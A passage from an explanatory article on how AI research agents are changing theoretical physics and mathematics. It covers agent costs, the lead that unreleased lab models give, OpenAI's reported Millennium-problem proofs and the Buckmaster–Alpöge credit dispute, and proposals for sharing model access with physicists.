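More importantly, the test set contains no major open problems, because the team told contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it. Each problem also starts late in the research process, after somebody has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation. In the team's experience, agents are poor at these earlier steps. They fixate on uninteresting details when proposing new problems, and when a problem is too hard, they seldom find an easier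 one that is still worth solving.

Larger tasks cost more, but a physicist can still afford some of them. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Astra at its highest setting cost an average of $27 per task, or about $16 an hour, and the most expensive 5% of runs cost over $90 each. Andreas Karch, who contributed to Raju's test, told Kagan-Kans that he has agents running 24 hours a day. At that hourly rate, running one agent all year would cost about $140,000, so Karch's free subscription from OpenAI is valuable even though others can buy access to the same model.

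Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind on some research tasks. Across 29 tasks in *PHYRD* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored a total of 140 out of 153, and DeepSeek v4 Pro, which a university could run on its own computers, scored 130. The gap between the best model and the open ones was much wider in Raju's test.

Leading theorists already use public models. Witten has credited Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses OpenAI's models for literature searches and for calculations that used to be too long. A physicist in Turkey reported that Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand.

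### What OpenAI did with more

Unreleased models have produced results that public ones had not. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), Andrew Strominger and three other physicists were stuck early in 2026 on a problem about how gluons scatter. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, which was publicly available, proposed a formula as the answer. An internal OpenAI model that Strominger called "Super Chat" then proved it after running for 12 hours. Physicists often accept a formula that passes enough checks, so the internal model mainly added certainty.

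The gap between public and unreleased models was wider in mathematics. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten unpublished lemmas as a challenge, having found beforehand that the best public models could prove only two. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a "glaring chasm" between public and proprietary efforts in that round.

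The clearest figures come from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same amount of work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), while Astra used less than a million to answer Raju's 50 problems.

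Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its attempted problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

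OpenAI does not appear to have published a cost for the Yang–Mills proof. The dates suggest that the proof came out of the company's effort to solve all the open Millennium problems with its internal model. That effort began on 1 September, and OpenAI dates the written proof to 9 September. It published the token totals on 8 September, so they can't cover all of the work. The proof could plausibly have cost millions of dollars, but this is a guess based on a different problem.

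The effect of the better model is hard to separate from that of so much computing, but one of OpenAI's intermediate results helps. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. At Astra's cost of $16 an hour per agent on research tasks, this would come to about $80,000, which a well-funded research group could afford. Outsiders therefore mainly lacked the model for that result, while for Navier–Stokes they also lacked the money.

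The lead that comes from access to an unreleased model may not last long. About six months before Kagan-Kans's article, a leading model failed the first problem Raju gave it. By September the best models could solve about 60% of his problems, and Astra then solved nearly all of them. A physicist who wants help with a calculation can usually wait a few months for a better model, but that is too long for someone racing to solve a famous problem, since OpenAI needed less than a week.

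Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents had solved important open problems in mathematics but had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Yang–Mills existence is an unusual exception because Jaffe and Witten had already set out what a solution should look like. For the largest questions in quantum gravity, nobody can say what would count as an answer, so extra computing helps less and theorists who work on them have less reason to envy the labs. Chandra and colleagues still expect harder problems to need more resources, and they worry about fairness in a field that has traditionally needed very little equipment.

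### The fear of losing ideas

Woit reported that people at the KITP workshop feared labs would exploit physicists' ideas, but he gave no example of this happening. Models are better at doing calculations than at choosing them, so if a model can do a calculation for a few dollars, the valuable part of a project is knowing which one to do. A physicist can reveal that in a conversation, and a lab employee with a better model could then finish the work first.

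The main precedent is a dispute over Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent most of a year working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on related equations, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. They built on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which an external force pushes the fluid and infinitely many layers of motion combine until the speed becomes infinite. The official problem requires a smooth force, but the force in the earlier results was not smooth.

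Buckmaster and Alpöge overcame this for the Euler equations in mid-August, and by 22 August they had a proof verified in Lean. They had not solved Navier–Stokes, which includes friction, but they had an unchecked proof for an easier version.

On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and began its own attempt. Its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. After Lean had checked it, the company contacted the two mathematicians to propose a joint announcement, but the talks broke down. Buckmaster published their results and a statement about OpenAI's conduct just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

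According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work. He also asked whether the drafts they had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part, though he did not claim to know. He alleged that Bubeck had pressed for Alpöge's removal as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor, and had responded to the prospect of publicity by asking, "Why would you ruin your career?"

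OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public, and said nobody had accessed their user data. It conceded that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck said he had only wanted to keep an Anthropic employee from becoming an author of OpenAI's own proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

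Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the two Navier–Stokes approaches were similar. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy was already known and the official problem lists the version with a force as one of its options. OpenAI says it assigned every option to some group of agents. But only OpenAI has the logs and training records that could settle the matter, so outsiders can't check its account.

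Even the undisputed facts are worrying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company made its attempt because of the rumours, saying "we were curious if ours could do it too". Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program is now enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A physicist at a workshop could set off a similar race just by mentioning apparent progress on a difficult problem. Keeping lab staff out of some sessions, as the KITP organisers did, would not stop such a rumour.

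Few physics problems are famous enough for a company to spend millions of dollars on them. But a rival at another university can also take an idea and finish it with a public model for $27 a task, so the fear of being overtaken is only partly about the labs and also concerns AI in general.

### Ways to share access

The proposals for narrowing the gap differ in whom they include and in what they cost the recipients.

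| Arrangement | Who benefits | Would they get unreleased models? | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs stop using unreleased models on advanced problems | All researchers | No, but the labs would not use them either | None |
| A shared pool of computing time | Anyone its managers admit | Only if a company supplies them | Depends on who pays and who chooses |
| Visiting posts at a lab | A few invited people | Often | Confidentiality, and a personal tie to the company |
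| Free subscriptions, or credits handed out at events | People the company picks, or those who attend | Usually not | Small, though recipients may hesitate to criticise the donor |

AGMAI opened its September advice by asking labs to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that the wider scientific community can't use. According to the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026), it also argued that the labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

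This is the fairest arrangement, but AGMAI can't enforce it. AHM accused OpenAI of ignoring the request by releasing its 722 papers a week later. The written Yang–Mills and QCD proofs are different because OpenAI says both predate the advice. A lab could also object that hard problems are one of the few ways left to measure a new model, which is how OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes effort.

AGMAI also recommended a weaker measure, which is easier for a lab to accept. With each result, a lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. If it releases many results at once, it should also report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) makes a similar case by comparing AI results with experiments, whose methods scientists have to describe. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work without the model, but they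 could learn how to organise their own agents, and disputes about priority would be easier to resolve.

AIFS is reportedly planning something closest to a shared pool. If universities or public funders bought the computing at list prices, physicists would owe the companies nothing, but they would get only public models. Only the labs can supply unreleased models, and they could later withdraw access. AGMAI recommends that existing non-profit institutions distribute the money that labs provide for understanding their proofs. Applying the same rule to computing time would be a partial safeguard, since neither the donors nor the first members of a group like AIFS would choose who receives it.

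Visiting posts give physicists the most powerful tools but the least independence. Strominger's group published its gluon result with an OpenAI vice president as a co-author. A physicist who gets access through one company may also have to leave out collaborators who work for another. Bubeck said that during the Navier–Stokes talks he had wanted to offer Buckmaster and Alpöge the internal model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but he did not know how to give it to an employee of Anthropic.

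Small gifts of credits could do more good than their size suggests. At the rates above, $500 in credits would pay for about 200 calculations like Raju's, or 18 longer research tasks. This would help most at universities with little money, but credits handed out at an invitation-only workshop would mainly reach people who are already well connected.

Some physicists reject all such arrangements. In *Would you invite a see-through Trojan horse into your home?*, Chanda Prescod-Weinstein (2026) argues that AI companies aim to deskill workers, hold down wages and concentrate wealth, and that colleagues who work with them are helping to close "the scientific commons". She does not use the models. In her view, wider access would make the problem worse because more physicists would come to depend on the same few companies.
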